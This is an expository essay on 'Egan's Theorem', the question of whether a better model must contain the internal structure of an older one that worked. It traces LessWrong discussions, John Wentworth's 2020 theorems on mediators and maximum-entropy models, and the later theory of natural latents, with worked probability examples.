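# Egan's Theorem: must a better model contain what an older model got right?

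## The saying, the question and the first answers, 1992 to 2020

Egan's law is the maxim that a new theory must "add up to normality", meaning that it must agree with the old theory wherever the old theory worked. The name comes from LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and artificial intelligence, whose members took the phrase from the science fiction writer Greg Egan. Physicists and philosophers of science call much the same idea the correspondence principle. A standard example is general relativity, which gives nearly the same predictions as Newton's law of gravity wherever gravity is weak. Egan's law is hard to dispute as a claim about predictions. In 2020 the researcher John Wentworth asked whether a stronger claim holds, that every better model must also contain, in some recognisable form, the internal structure that produced the old model's correct predictions. Such structure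 might be a hidden cause or a division of the world into objects. Wentworth gave the name Egan's Theorem to the result that would settle this question, and asked whether anyone had already proved it.

### A line from a novel

The phrase goes back to Egan's *Quarantine* (1992), although LessWrong for a time credited a different Egan novel, *Permutation City*. The philosopher Callender (2018) summarises the plot of *Quarantine* in *Can We Quarantine the Quantum Blight?*. In the novel, human observation collapses quantum wavefunctions, forcing things with many possible states into a single one. These collapses kill aliens, who respond by shutting the solar system inside an impenetrable shield.

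Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose essays became LessWrong's founding texts, presented the line as a law. His essay "Living in Many Worlds", which LessWrong's *Adding Up to Normality* dates to 5 June 2008, answered readers who had trouble with the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. On that interpretation, every possible outcome of a quantum event occurs, each in its own branch of reality. Some readers disliked the idea of constantly splitting into countless copies. Others wondered whether buckling a seat belt in this branch makes another self more likely to leave it unbuckled. Yudkowsky told them to remember Egan's law. He argued that apples kept falling after Einstein's theory replaced Newton's, and that they keep falling in every branch. He advised anyone who derives a strange plan for daily life from quantum physics to drop it.

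The essay mixes three claims: that a new theory must match past observations, that it must leave ordinary statements true, and that it must leave practical advice unchanged. People have defended all three under the same name, but an argument for one often doesn't support the others.

The claim about observations is the safest. One LessWrong commenter recalled measuring the acceleration of a falling object in a school physics class, at about 9.8 metres per second squared. Relativity has to yield that figure too, however odd the theory sounds. The claim still allows a new theory to predict surprising things that no one has yet observed. Another commenter imagined the discovery of a law that lets anyone fly by speaking a certain nonsense word, which would leave every old measurement correct.

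Keeping ordinary statements true is a much stronger requirement. The LessWrong user Esar tried to formalise it in *Adding up to normality*, a post written no later than March 2016. Let *n* be ordinary language and *t* the language of a theory. The theory has the "Egan property" if for every sentence *a* in *n* there is a sentence *α* in *t* such that *a* is true if and only if *α* is true. Egan's law is then the claim that if *t* is true, *t* has the Egan property. The counterpart of "the apple is green" would be a sentence about which wavelengths of light the apple's surface reflects. A theory lacks the property if it implies that the apple isn't really green, or if it cannot account for colour at all.

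Taken literally, the formula is far too weak. "If and only if" compares only truth values, so any theory with one true sentence and one false sentence passes, because every true ordinary sentence can be paired with the true one and every false ordinary sentence with the false one. Esar's prose requires the paired sentences to describe the same phenomenon, but the formula omits this condition. Esar did see that the link could also be too strong. On Alfred Tarski's definition of truth, a sentence is true just in case its translation into another language holds. If *α* were only a translation of *a*, the theory could not explain anything, because talk of wavelengths must have more content than talk of green. The link between old and new sentences must therefore be stronger than matching truth values but weaker than translation. Esar did not define such a link, and Wentworth encountered the same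 problem in 2020.

Most of the thread under Esar's post concerned a stick in a glass of water. Esar had seen such sticks bend and swell many times, yet on the correct theory the stick stays straight. A true theory can therefore overturn an observation, so the law seems false. The reply was that Esar had misreported the observation, because an observer can safely record only that the *image* of the stick was bent. Optics may imply that the image misrepresents the stick, but a theory on which no such image ever occurred can be rejected at once. Esar accepted this, then asked what was left of the law, since a theory with no external world can also preserve normality if normality consists only of appearances. A commenter answered that such a theory does not predict a blue sky, whereas physics does, so past observations still count in favour of physics. That answer seems right to me as a point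 about evidence, but it gives up the idea that ordinary statements are themselves protected from being overturned.

The LessWrong essay *Reality is weirdly normal* makes a similar argument. Its author distinguishes the phenomenon, meaning the human world as people encounter it, from beliefs about that world. A finished science must include an explanation of how those beliefs arose, "though not necessarily a validation of them".

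Esar was mainly arguing against the claim that many-worlds cannot threaten free will because it all adds up to normality. If the law guarantees only appearances, that argument fails, because a true theory could explain why people seem to have free will while implying that they have none. Yudkowsky did not think practical advice had to stay entirely the same under a new theory. He thought many-worlds made average utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by average rather than total wellbeing, look more attractive. LessWrong's *Egan's law*, an older entry on the phrase, offers only a "weaker extension" to ethics, on which moral theories ought generally to explain why eating babies is wrong. Callender attacks philosophers who isolate the puzzles of quantum mechanics and carry on as before. Whether advice and goals survive a new theory is a separate problem from the one Wentworth posed.

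### Hidden causes and short files

Wentworth's question starts from the claim about observations, and stating it requires a few terms from probability and information theory. Suppose Anna and Ben work in the same office and commute on the same railway line. Each morning their manager records whether each of them was late. The two entries are *observables*, variables that people can measure and that rival accounts must all predict. A *model* is a probability distribution over the observables, usually with an account of how they arise. In one such model, the line breaks down on 20% of days. Anna and Ben are each late with probability 90% on those days and 10% on other days. The state of the line is a *latent variable*, a variable in the model that nobody observes but that explains the observables.

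In this model, Anna and Ben are each late on 26% of days. If Anna is late, the probability that Ben is late too rises to 65%, because her lateness is evidence of a breakdown. But once the manager knows the state of the line, Anna's lateness doesn't change the probability that Ben is late. Statisticians call this *conditional independence*, meaning that the two observables are independent given the latent.

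*Entropy* is the average uncertainty about a variable, in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, a certain outcome has zero, and Anna's lateness has about 0.83. Entropy is also roughly the average number of bits an efficient code needs to record each outcome. Such a code uses about log₂(1/*p*) bits for an outcome to which the model gives probability *p*, so a model that gives high probability to what actually happens yields a short file. A manager who treats Anna's and Ben's lateness as unrelated needs about 1.65 bits a day to store the record. The railway model reduces this to about 1.46, which saves about 190 bits over a thousand days. A complete file must also contain the model, because the record can't be decoded without it.

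### The question of September 2020

Wentworth's post, "Egan's Theorem?", is dated 13 September 2020 on LessWrong. He began with examples from physics. Quantum mechanics had to reproduce classical mechanics across most of the macroscopic world. Special and general relativity had to reproduce Galilean relativity and Newtonian gravity wherever those worked. Statistical mechanics had to recover the fluid theory of heat, and Maxwell's equations had to agree with the older, narrower equations for static electricity, currents, magnetic fields and light.

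Wentworth then imagined that the whole universe undergoes a phase change tomorrow and its macroscopic laws become entirely different. The old laws would still have worked until then, and any complete new theory would have to be consistent with that fact. His argument does not require anyone to expect the future to resemble the past, so his question is separate from the problem of induction, which asks what justifies that expectation.

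The theorem he had in mind starts with a pattern in some data, one that is very unlikely to arise by chance or that allows a good deal of compression. For any model of the data, one of two things would then hold:

- the model has some property that corresponds to the pattern; or
- the model is "wrong" or "incomplete", in the sense, for example, that someone can construct a strictly better model or show that this one consistently fails to predict the pattern.

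How useful the theorem is depends on the property. If the property is only "the model predicts the pattern", the theorem is true but useless, because a model without that property fails to predict the pattern and so is wrong by definition. Wentworth wanted patterns that constrain a model's internal structure. He suggested approximate conditional independencies, like the one between Anna and Ben, and abstractions or embedded submodels, which are smaller models inside a larger one. For abstractions and submodels, the theorem should give a way to find the smaller model.

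Two models can agree on every prediction about Anna and Ben and still disagree about the latent. The manager could replace the railway model with a table of four probabilities that predicts exactly as well without mentioning trains: both late 17%, only Anna 9%, only Ben 9%, neither 65%. Another model could use a different hidden cause, which occurs on about 40% of days and makes each of them late independently with probability about 65%, with nobody ever late on other days. With unrounded values, this model gives the same four probabilities. A structural theorem therefore has to assume something more, either about the data or about the latent.

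### The replies

Charlie Steiner, another LessWrong writer, answered that nothing guarantees that properties will continue to hold or that there will be a simple mapping between theories. With some effort, he wrote, one can build perverse Turing machines (idealised computers, here standing in for theories) as counterexamples. But he thought that simple properties tend to generalise, in a probabilistic sense, even from an incomplete model. He cited Minimum Message Length, a method that chooses the hypothesis that minimises the combined length of the hypothesis and the encoded data. Its theoretical basis is the Solomonoff prior, which gives more weight to shorter programs.

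Wentworth replied that this answered a different question. He was asking whether a pattern would carry over to other *models* of the same world, not to other times or other parts of the world. He also knew of no theorem or counterexample showing that a simple mapping was not guaranteed, and asked Steiner for one.

Steiner then offered two interpretations. The first is that if classical mechanics predicts some past data with 75% accuracy, no later theory will change that score, which is a tautology about the data. The second, interesting one is that if an old theory explains the data very well using a concept such as point particles, a later theory must have an especially simple relation to that concept. Steiner thought this was false. He suspected that there is generally no relation much simpler than reconstructing the data from the new theory and then working out the point particles again.

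Wentworth said he was claiming exactly the opposite, at least where the old theory has a simple structure. In his example, someone compresses a terabyte of data to a gigabyte, then finds a different model that compresses it to 500 megabytes. There should be a relationship between the two models that one can express without expanding the whole terabyte. If there is none, the models must be capturing different patterns, and a third model should exist that captures both and compresses the data further.

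Steiner's route is hard to improve on if only the length of the translation counts. The 500-megabyte file reproduces the terabyte exactly, so a short program can unpack it, run the old fitting procedure on the result and output the old model. Write *K*(*x* | *y*) for the length of the shortest program that turns *y* into *x*. Then *K*(old model | new file) is at most the length of the fitting procedure plus a small constant for the unpacking. This holds for any old model that a short recipe can extract from the data, even if the two models have no internal structure in common, so a short description of the old model given the new one is not evidence of shared structure. Wentworth's demand therefore depends entirely on the condition that the translation not expand the terabyte, which limits the work of translation rather than its length. A cap on the translating program's running time or memory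 would be one way to make that condition precise, but neither man proposed one.

Wentworth has some support on another point, because the two models must exploit largely the same redundancy. The old model removes 999 of the file's 1,000 gigabytes and the new one removes 999.5. If they exploited entirely separate regularities, their savings would add up, and a combined model would remove 1,998.5 gigabytes from a 1,000-gigabyte file, which is impossible. The two may still represent the shared redundancy quite differently, as the railway model and the manager's table do.

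Steiner tried to define the relationship between the old and new models. He suggested that the old model should become easier to compress for someone who has the new model's code, because the two share pieces. He easily found counterexamples, the most obvious being an old model that is already extremely simple. Newton's law of gravitation fits on one line, and knowing general relativity could hardly shorten it. Since Newton's and Einstein's theories are plainly related, this is more a reason to doubt compression as a measure of the relationship than to doubt the relationship itself. Steiner reported, however, that whenever he formalised the problem, the property tended to disappear. Wentworth attributed this to the use of Turing machines. He argued that they are black boxes, and that the only structure they make easy to handle is the composition of functions, which has little to do with the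 structure he cared about. He conceded that he still did not know what the "relationship" should be.

Among the other commenters, one mentioned Bohr's correspondence principle and suggested a "general" version for use outside physics. Another saw a likeness to Noether's theorem, which derives a conserved quantity from each continuous symmetry of a physical system, so that there too a pattern implies a definite feature of the theory. A third objected that the founders of quantum mechanics wanted to explain new observations. This commenter added that the passage from quantum to classical behaviour remains an open problem, because nobody knows how a single outcome emerges from the several that the theory allows. The same commenter accepted the relativity examples, so the objection undermines only one of Wentworth's illustrations and does not settle the question.

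That commenter also came closest to a definition, proposing that there should be a structure-preserving map between any two models of the same observations, either direct or through a third, more accurate model. Category theorists would draw this as a commuting diagram, in which every route along the arrows between two points gives the same result. Here, going from the observations straight to the old model should give the same result as going to the new model first and then translating. Wentworth agreed that something like this would capture the idea. But Steiner's procedure of unpacking and refitting also makes such a diagram commute, so a definition would have to restrict which arrows are allowed. Wentworth proved two theorems of his own that October and November.

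## Wentworth's two theorems of October and November 2020

Wentworth ended *Egan's Theorem* by asking whether he was only looking for "some standard property in statistics". The nearest precedent comes from physicists who study time series. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, asked what an observer must remember about a process's past to predict its future as well as possible. Their answer is the process's *causal states*. Two pasts belong to the same causal state if and only if they give the same probabilities for every possible future.

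Suppose a railway line breaks down with probability 60% if it broke down the day before and 20% if it did not, whatever happened earlier. This process has two causal states, "broke down yesterday" and "ran yesterday". An observer who remembers the last two days sorts the past into four groups instead of two, but predicts no better. Each of the four groups lies inside one causal state, so anyone who knows the group can work out the causal state. Shalizi and Crutchfield proved in general that if a way of sorting pasts predicts as well as the causal states, each of its groups lies inside a single causal state, apart from pasts that have probability zero. Such a sorting can therefore differ from the causal states only by dividing them more finely.

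The proof uses the fact that the entropy of an average of two different distributions is higher than the average of their entropies. A group that mixes pasts from two causal states has to use one forecast for both, and this forecast is an average of the two states' distributions, so the mixed group predicts worse. On the railway line, an observer who ignores the past forecasts a breakdown with probability one third every day and has 0.92 bits of uncertainty about tomorrow. Remembering yesterday reduces this to 0.80 bits.

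This is close to what Wentworth wanted, since a pattern in the data forces a matching structure in every equally good rival. But the result covers only states that an observer can compute from earlier observations, and a hidden cause need not be such a state. *Prediction and Generation of Binary Markov Processes* (Ruebeck, James and colleagues, 2017) discusses a model for which the distinction matters. In a sequence of bits, each bit copies the one before it with probability 10% and is otherwise a fresh coin toss. The causal state is the last bit, which has an entropy of one bit. The rival model has a hidden variable that settles in advance how the next bit will arise. Its value is "toss" 90% of the time, "the next bit is 0" 5% of the time and "the next bit is 1" 5% of the time. This model generates exactly the same sequences, but its hidden variable has an entropy of only about 0.57 bits.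 The value "toss" is unrelated to the last bit, so nobody can recover the causal state from the hidden variable.

### The October theorem

Wentworth's October theorem allows hidden variables of any kind. It concerns two observables, X₁ and X₂, and an observer who has enough data to know their joint distribution exactly but cannot look inside the process that produces them. A theory is any program that turns random inputs into values of X₁ and X₂ with the right probabilities. If the observables depend on each other, every such program must contain something upstream of both that accounts for the dependence. A hidden variable U accounts for it, and is called a *mediator*, if X₁ and X₂ are independent given U.

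Wentworth wanted a mediator that contains only what all the others must contain. He called it U\* and asked for two properties:

- X₁ and X₂ are independent given U\*; and
- every mediator U determines U\*, except perhaps for random noise unrelated to the observables.

If U\* exists, every theory that accounts for the data has to include its information, whatever else the theory contains. Wentworth proved that U\* exists exactly when the observables vary independently apart from a deterministic constraint. This means that there are functions f₁ and f₂ such that f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) with probability 1, and that X₁ and X₂ are independent once this common value is known. In symbols,

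P(x₁, x₂) = P(f₁(x₁)) · P(x₁ | f₁(x₁)) · P(x₂ | f₂(x₂)) if f₁(x₁) = f₂(x₂), and 0 otherwise.

U\* can then be the common value itself.

For an example, suppose Anna and Ben's firm has a north office and a south office, and each morning a fair coin decides where both of them will work. Anna has two desks to choose from in each office, Ben has two others, and they choose at random without consulting each other. The observables are Anna's desk and Ben's desk, with four possible values each:

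| | Ben: north 1 | Ben: north 2 | Ben: south 1 | Ben: south 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna: north 1 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| Anna: north 2 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| Anna: south 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Anna: south 2 | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |

Either desk determines the office, and the desks are independent given the office. U\* is therefore the office, which corresponds to the block in the table.

Every mediator must determine the office. If one did not, both offices would be possible for some value *u* of the mediator. Since the desks are independent given *u*, there would then be a positive chance of finding Anna in the north and Ben in the south on the same day, but the table gives this probability zero. The same argument works for any deterministic constraint.

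The converse is that no other kind of distribution has a U\*. To prove it, Wentworth used the fact that X₁ and X₂ are themselves mediators. Once Anna's desk is known, nothing about it remains uncertain, so it is independent of Ben's, and the same holds with the desks swapped. Since every mediator determines U\*, either observable alone must fix the probabilities of U\*. If *x*₁ and *x*₂ can occur together, the probabilities of U\* given *x*₁ must therefore equal those given *x*₂.

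These probabilities therefore stay the same when we move along a row or column of the table from one possible cell to another. They are constant across each connected block of possible cells, so U\* can carry no information about the observables beyond which block they fall in. Since U\* also has to make X₁ and X₂ independent, X₁ and X₂ must be independent inside each block.

Most distributions fail this test. Two fair bits that agree 90% of the time are one example. Both are 0 with probability 45%, both are 1 with probability 45%, and each of the two mismatches has probability 5%. All four cells are possible, so they form a single block, and U\* could only be a constant or unrelated noise. Conditioning on either would leave the bits dependent, so no U\* exists. Many mediators exist, including each of the bits, but they have no informative part in common.

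Anna's and Ben's lateness fails for the same reason, since all four combinations of late and punctual occur. The manager's railway model may be correct, but a model can be accurate without including the state of the line. As shown earlier, a quite different hidden cause gives the same four probabilities.

In such cases, Wentworth could still save part of the result by applying the theorem to f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) instead of to X₁ and X₂ themselves. Suppose that Ben prefers whichever desk is nearer to Anna's. The desks are then no longer independent given the office, so the full theorem fails. But the constraint still holds, because the same office can still be worked out from either desk. Every mediator between the desks must still determine the office, although the office no longer fully explains how the desks are related.

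The condition in the October theorem has been known since 1973, although Wentworth did not cite the earlier work. The information theorists Péter Gács and János Körner studied how much randomness two people can extract in common when each sees only one of two correlated variables. *A short proof of the Gács-Körner theorem* (Csirmaz, 2023) puts part of their result in a form that matches Wentworth's. It requires a variable Z such that X and Y are independent given Z, X and Z are independent given Y, and Y and Z are independent given X. Such a Z exists only if the joint table splits into blocks with independence inside each. Wentworth's argument from X₁ and X₂ as mediators produces exactly these three requirements. The answer to his closing question is therefore partly yes, though the standard property belongs to information theory. He added an application to rival theories, in which every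 theory's hidden variables must determine the block label.

### From exact constraints to physics

Most equations in the hard sciences are deterministic constraints, but real measurements rarely satisfy them exactly. Wentworth's answer was to pool many observations. A few particles give little information about the temperature of a gas, but a large group gives a very precise estimate, and another large group from the same gas should give nearly the same one. Temperature is then a nearly deterministic constraint between the two groups. Pressure works the same way, and laws such as PV = nRT, which links a gas's pressure and volume to its amount and temperature, become constraints between quantities estimated this way.

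He made the same argument about the gravitational constant. Physicists expect to get the same number when they calculate it from different sets of measurements. To the extent that they do, any future theory that explains the agreement should contain something that corresponds to the constant. This is the closest either theorem comes to the original examples of Egan's law, because it would carry a quantity from Newton's theory into theories not yet written.

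But the argument depends on a version of the theorem for approximate constraints, which the October post did not prove. Wentworth assumed that the theorem would generalise "in the obvious way". There is some reason for caution, because a very small change in the data can eliminate the U\* of the exact theorem. The LessWrong post *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* gives the example of a fair bit and its copy. If the copy is perfect, U\* is the bit itself. If the copy is replaced with a fresh coin toss 1% of the time, knowing one variable still removes 0.955 bits of uncertainty about the other, but all four combinations become possible, so U\* no longer exists. An approximate theorem has to show that something close to U\* still exists after this change. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) later proved a version that tolerates approximation.

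### The November theorem

Wentworth published another result in November 2020, in *A Correspondence Theorem in the Maximum Entropy Framework*. He wrote it before the October theorem, and its shortcomings partly inspired that theorem. It applies only to models built by *maximum entropy*, a method he took from the physicist E. T. Jaynes.

Wentworth illustrated the method with his own version of a problem from Jaynes. A widget company sells about 40 green, 20 red and 10 blue widgets on an average day, and it needs to assign probabilities to tomorrow's sales. Infinitely many distributions have these averages, and Jaynes's rule is to choose the one with the highest entropy. One justification is that this choice adds as little information as possible beyond the averages. Another, from statistical mechanics, is that the vast majority of distributions that fit the averages are very close to this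 one.

The resulting model always has the same form:

P(x) = (1/Z) · exp(λ · (f(x) − μ)).

Here f(x) lists the *features* of an outcome, which for the widgets are the numbers sold in each colour, and μ lists their known averages. Each feature has a multiplier in λ, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The right multipliers minimize Z. If the company later learns that daily green sales have a variance of 10, it adds this as another feature with its own multiplier and solves the problem again.

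Suppose two analysts query the same large database. Analyst 1 builds model 1 from the averages of some features, and analyst 2 builds model 2 from the averages of other features. All the averages are correct, and model 2 predicts better. Wentworth proved that either a third model predicts strictly better than model 2, or model 2 already implies the right averages for model 1's features.

The third model is the maximum entropy model with both sets of features. We can compare it with model 2 by averaging ln P(x) over the real data. Since the features' averages are correct, the term λ · (f(x) − μ) averages to zero and leaves −ln Z, so a smaller Z means better predictions. The combined model minimises Z over the multipliers for both sets of features. Model 2 minimises the same Z, but with model 1's multipliers fixed at zero. Searching a larger set cannot give a higher minimum, so the combined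 model never does worse than model 2.

The combined model may do exactly as well as model 2. In that case, if the minimum is unique, as it usually is, model 1's multipliers must be zero, and the combined model is the same as model 2. The combined model has the right averages for model 1's features by construction, so model 2 must have them too.

A small example shows how a better model can lack something that an older one got right. Let X and Y record whether it stayed dry today in each of two neighbouring towns, with 1 for dry and 0 for rain. Model 1 uses only the fact that X = 1 on 90% of days. Model 2 uses only the fact that X = Y on 95% of days. Maximum entropy gives these probabilities:

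| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Combined model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both towns dry | 45% | 47.5% | 85.5% |
| Only the first dry | 45% | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Only the second dry | 5% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| Rain in both | 5% | 47.5% | 9.5% |
| Bits needed per day | 1.469 | 1.286 | 0.755 |

Model 2 is better than model 1 because it needs fewer bits, but it implies that the first town has rain on half of all days, when the true figure is one in ten. According to the theorem, this is a defect that adding model 1's feature will repair. A record without any model would need two bits a day. Model 1 saves 0.531 bits of that and model 2 saves 0.714. The combined model saves the sum, 1.245, because the two facts are entirely separate here. Wentworth had told Steiner that it should be possible to combine two unrelated compressions of a file into a better one, and the November theorem shows how to do this for maximum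 entropy models.

Wentworth wrote that, without the mathematics, the underlying phenomenon seems "kind of trivial". Each model contains some true facts about the data, and either model 2 already contains them all or a combination of the two models contains more facts than model 2. He thought the theorem goes further in two ways. It explicitly constructs the better model, which is fairly simple, and it allows the features to be quite rich. For instance, the independence of two observables can be written as an infinite list of constraints on averages, each of the form E[g(X₁)h(X₂)] = E[g(X₁)] · E[h(X₂)].

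Even so, independence between observables is a property of the data. In the railway model, Anna's and Ben's lateness are independent given something that nobody observes, and no average over the manager's records can express this. The November theorem therefore adds little to the result Wentworth had called useless in September, that a good model must predict the pattern. When a commenter asked whether it would be a problem if the final model kept model 2's strange set of concepts, Wentworth replied that model 1's features would be there too, explicitly or implicitly. But he conceded that features are an imperfect stand-in for causal structure, which is much closer to what people mean by a model's concepts.

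"Implicitly" is also weaker than it sounds, because a fact from the old model that is only implicit in the new one may be lost at the next update. Two models can agree now and respond differently to the next piece of evidence. Wentworth's example is the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Its kurtosis, the average of x⁴, is 3. If one analyst includes this as an explicit feature and another leaves it out, their models are identical. Both analysts then learn that the average of x⁶ is not the 15 that a standard normal implies. The explicit model keeps its kurtosis of 3, while the other model's kurtosis can change. Wentworth picked 2 for the new average without working it out, but that value is impossible here, since a variance of 1 and a kurtosis of 3 force the average of x⁶ to be at least 9. The example works with a value of 12, because the kurtosis of the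 model without the explicit feature falls below 3.

Both theorems also assume that the true distribution of the observables is perfectly known, an assumption that Wentworth said he would really like to remove. In the November theorem, this assumption guarantees that every average is exactly right. Averages from a limited sample contain errors, and a model that adds a badly estimated feature can predict new data worse than one that leaves it out. The October theorem relies on the assumption even more, because whether U\* exists depends on which combinations have a probability of exactly zero. If a thousand days pass without Anna working in the north while Ben works in the south, or the reverse, this may be because it cannot happen or because it happens once in a million days. The record is the same in both cases, but U\* exists only if it cannot happen.

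## Natural latents: when one model's concepts can be found in another, 2021 to 2026

After considering in *Egan's Theorem* whether a new theory must keep the abstractions of an old one, Wentworth turned to abstraction itself. The natural abstraction hypothesis, which Wentworth (2021) set out in *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, starts from the idea that most details of a physical system make no difference far away from it, and that a short summary can hold those that do. According to the hypothesis, these summaries are the concepts people use, and many different kinds of mind would learn roughly the same ones. Wentworth hoped eventually to build an "abstraction thermometer", an algorithm to identify the abstractions in any environment. About six months later, his progress update listed among its main posts "Information At A Distance Is Mediated By Deterministic Constraints", a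 title similar to the condition in his theorem of October 2020. He still lacked a theorem for constraints that hold only approximately. Wentworth and Lorell published one in September 2025, in a paper on when a scientific concept is certain to carry over into later theories.

### Mediation and redundancy

The paper relies on two properties that a latent may have. One is mediation, which Wentworth had already used in October 2020 and which means that the observables are independent given the latent. The other is *redundancy*, which means that anyone can work out the latent from either observable alone. Wentworth and Lorell illustrate redundancy with a photograph of a bike, cut into small patches. Each patch of the bike reveals the bike's colour, but the colour need not mediate between the patches, since they may also share the same lighting.

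The temperature of a gas has both properties, at least approximately. It is redundant because any two large chunks of the gas give nearly the same estimate of it, as Wentworth argued in 2020. It also mediates between the chunks if they are some distance apart and the gas is at thermal equilibrium. Once the temperature is known, the positions and speeds of the particles in one chunk give almost no further information about those in the other. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent with both properties a *natural latent*.

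Two quantities from information theory measure how far a latent is from being an exact natural latent. H(A | B) is the average uncertainty about A that remains after learning B. I(A; B | C) is how much learning B reduces the uncertainty about A for someone who already knows C. The mediation error of a latent Λ is I(X₁; X₂ | Λ), and its redundancy errors are H(Λ | X₁) and H(Λ | X₂). All three errors are zero for an exact natural latent.

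### A mediator determines whatever is redundant

The central theorem says that if M mediates between X₁ and X₂, and R is redundant, then M determines R. The post *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, from July 2024, compares the mediator to a pipe. If information can travel between X₁ and X₂ only through the pipe, anything present at both ends must have passed through it. With errors, the theorem becomes

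H(R | M) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | M) + H(R | X₁) + H(R | X₂),

so the uncertainty about R is at most the mediation error plus the two redundancy errors. If neither redundancy error exceeds ε, this is the mediation error plus 2ε.

Wentworth and Lorell prove it with diagrams, but *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* shows that a few standard inequalities are enough. First, split the uncertainty about R into the part that X₁ would remove and the part that would remain:

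H(R | M) = I(R; X₁ | M) + H(R | M, X₁).

The last term is at most H(R | X₁), because knowing M as well can only reduce the average uncertainty. The other term is the information that R gives about X₁ to someone who knows M. Learning X₂ together with R would give at least as much, so

I(R; X₁ | M) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | M) + I(X₁; R | M, X₂).

The final term is at most H(R | X₂), since learning R can't provide more information than the uncertainty about R that remains once X₂ is known. Adding the pieces gives the theorem.

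The argument treats R and M as parts of one joint distribution, although they may come from two people's separate models. Readers who doubt this step can replace entropies with the lengths of shortest programs, and the derivation stays almost the same.

The bound is useless for Anna and Ben. Someone who knows only whether Anna was late still has 0.36 bits of uncertainty about the state of the line, and the same is true for Ben. The bound therefore allows a rival mediator to leave up to 0.73 bits of uncertainty about the line, more than the line's entire entropy of 0.72 bits. The bound should be this loose, because a quite different hidden cause fits the same records.

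More data changes the result. Suppose ten employees use the line, and the manager treats five as one observable and the other five as another. Each group leaves only 0.034 bits of uncertainty about the state of the line, so any latent that makes the two groups independent must determine that state to within 0.07 bits. Wentworth and Lorell likewise recommend grouping 1,000 rolls of a biased die into two batches of 500, which works much better than treating each roll as a separate observable.

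The theorem also works for the fair bit and its 1% faulty copy, where the October 2020 result failed. The copy leaves only 0.045 bits of uncertainty about the original, so every mediator between the two leaves at most that much.

### The translation theorem

Wentworth and Lorell apply this to two people, Alice and Bob, who have each learned a model of the same environment. Their models give the same probabilities for X₁ and X₂ but may use completely different latents. Each latent must mediate between X₁ and X₂, so that each model fully explains how the two are related. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses. By the translation theorem, she has this guarantee if and only if her latent is natural.

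One direction follows at once from the central theorem. Alice's natural latent is redundant and Bob's latent mediates, so Bob's latent determines Alice's.

For the other direction, suppose Alice has the guarantee. Bob can use X₁ as his latent, since each observable is a mediator, as in the October proof. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so her latent must be a function of X₂ too. This makes it redundant, and since it already mediates, it is natural. The proof requires Alice's latent to mediate because she could otherwise choose a constant, which is a function of every variable but explains none of the dependence between X₁ and X₂.

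The approximate versions of the two directions match to within a factor of two. If Alice's latent can be recovered to within δ bits from every exact mediator, both its redundancy errors must be at most δ. Conversely, if both errors are at most δ, the latent can be recovered to within 2δ bits. If Bob's latent is also natural, each latent determines the other, and the two models have the same concept under different names.

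In the exact case, the condition for a natural latent is the same as the October 2020 condition. Redundancy gives the deterministic constraint, f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) = Λ, and mediation means that X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ. Anna and Ben's office is therefore a natural latent.

The theorem gives Egan's law a test that scientists could apply before the next theory arrives. It also gives exact conditions for Wentworth's earlier argument about the gravitational constant. If each of two bodies of data, taken alone, yields a close estimate of the constant, then the constant must carry over into any later theory that makes the same predictions about both and whose latents explain all the dependence between them. The predictions must agree exactly, because the guarantee can fail if they differ even slightly. The later theory must also have latents, and the manager's table of four probabilities,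 for example, has none.

The guarantee is also weaker than Wentworth's original demand in one respect. He had wanted to translate between two compressed files without unpacking the whole terabyte, but the theorem does not limit how much computation the translation takes. Bob's latent could be an encrypted copy of Alice's. Hers would then be a function of his, and H(Λᴬ | Λᴮ) would be zero, but computing it without the key might take longer than the age of the universe. When Bob uses X₁ as his latent, the "translation" means working out Alice's latent again from the data, much as Steiner had suggested in 2020. The theorem therefore guarantees that the information in the old concept survives, but someone who looks inside the new model may still be unable to find it.

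### Two thousand coin flips

Wentworth and Lorell give a numerical example. Carol has a biased coin and considers every bias between 0 and 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times (X₁), notes the median (in effect, whether heads or tails came up more often), then flips it another 1,000 times (X₂). The bias mediates exactly between X₁ and X₂ because the flips are independent given the bias. The median of X₁ is nearly redundant. X₁ determines it completely, and X₂ leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it, because the medians of the two batches usually differ only when the coin is close to fair.

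With a mediation error of zero and a redundancy error of 0.058 bits, the bias determines the median to within 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits, by the theorem. Because one of the two redundancy errors is zero, 0.058 bits is also a valid bound. The true figure is about 0.041 bits.

In this example, the mediator and the redundant variable are different, and neither is a very good natural latent. The two batches share about 3.9 bits, and the median accounts for less than one bit of that, so it mediates badly. The bias mediates perfectly, but it has infinitely many digits, and no finite number of flips can determine them all. Rounding the bias is a compromise, since each extra digit improves mediation but makes the latent harder to work out from a single batch.

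### The conjecture about noisy latents

Wentworth and Lorell earlier used a looser definition of redundancy, which lets Carol's bias qualify as a natural latent. It requires only that someone who knows one observable learns almost nothing more about the latent from the other, so I(Λ; X₂ | X₁) and I(Λ; X₁ | X₂) are small. They call latents that satisfy mediation *stochastic* natural latents if they meet this looser condition and *deterministic* natural latents if they meet the stricter one. Carol's bias has a mediation error of zero. Its redundancy errors under the looser definition are about half a bit each, because a second batch always improves the estimate a little.

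The looser definition complicates translation because a stochastic latent can contain noise. Alice could toss a coin in private and attach the result to her latent. Neither observable gives any information about the toss, so the enlarged latent still qualifies, but Bob cannot know the result. The older version of the central theorem therefore needed an extra assumption about how the two latents were related. But stochastic natural latents are easier to find in real data. As *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* explains, a researcher can look for three variables, each of which mediates between the other two.

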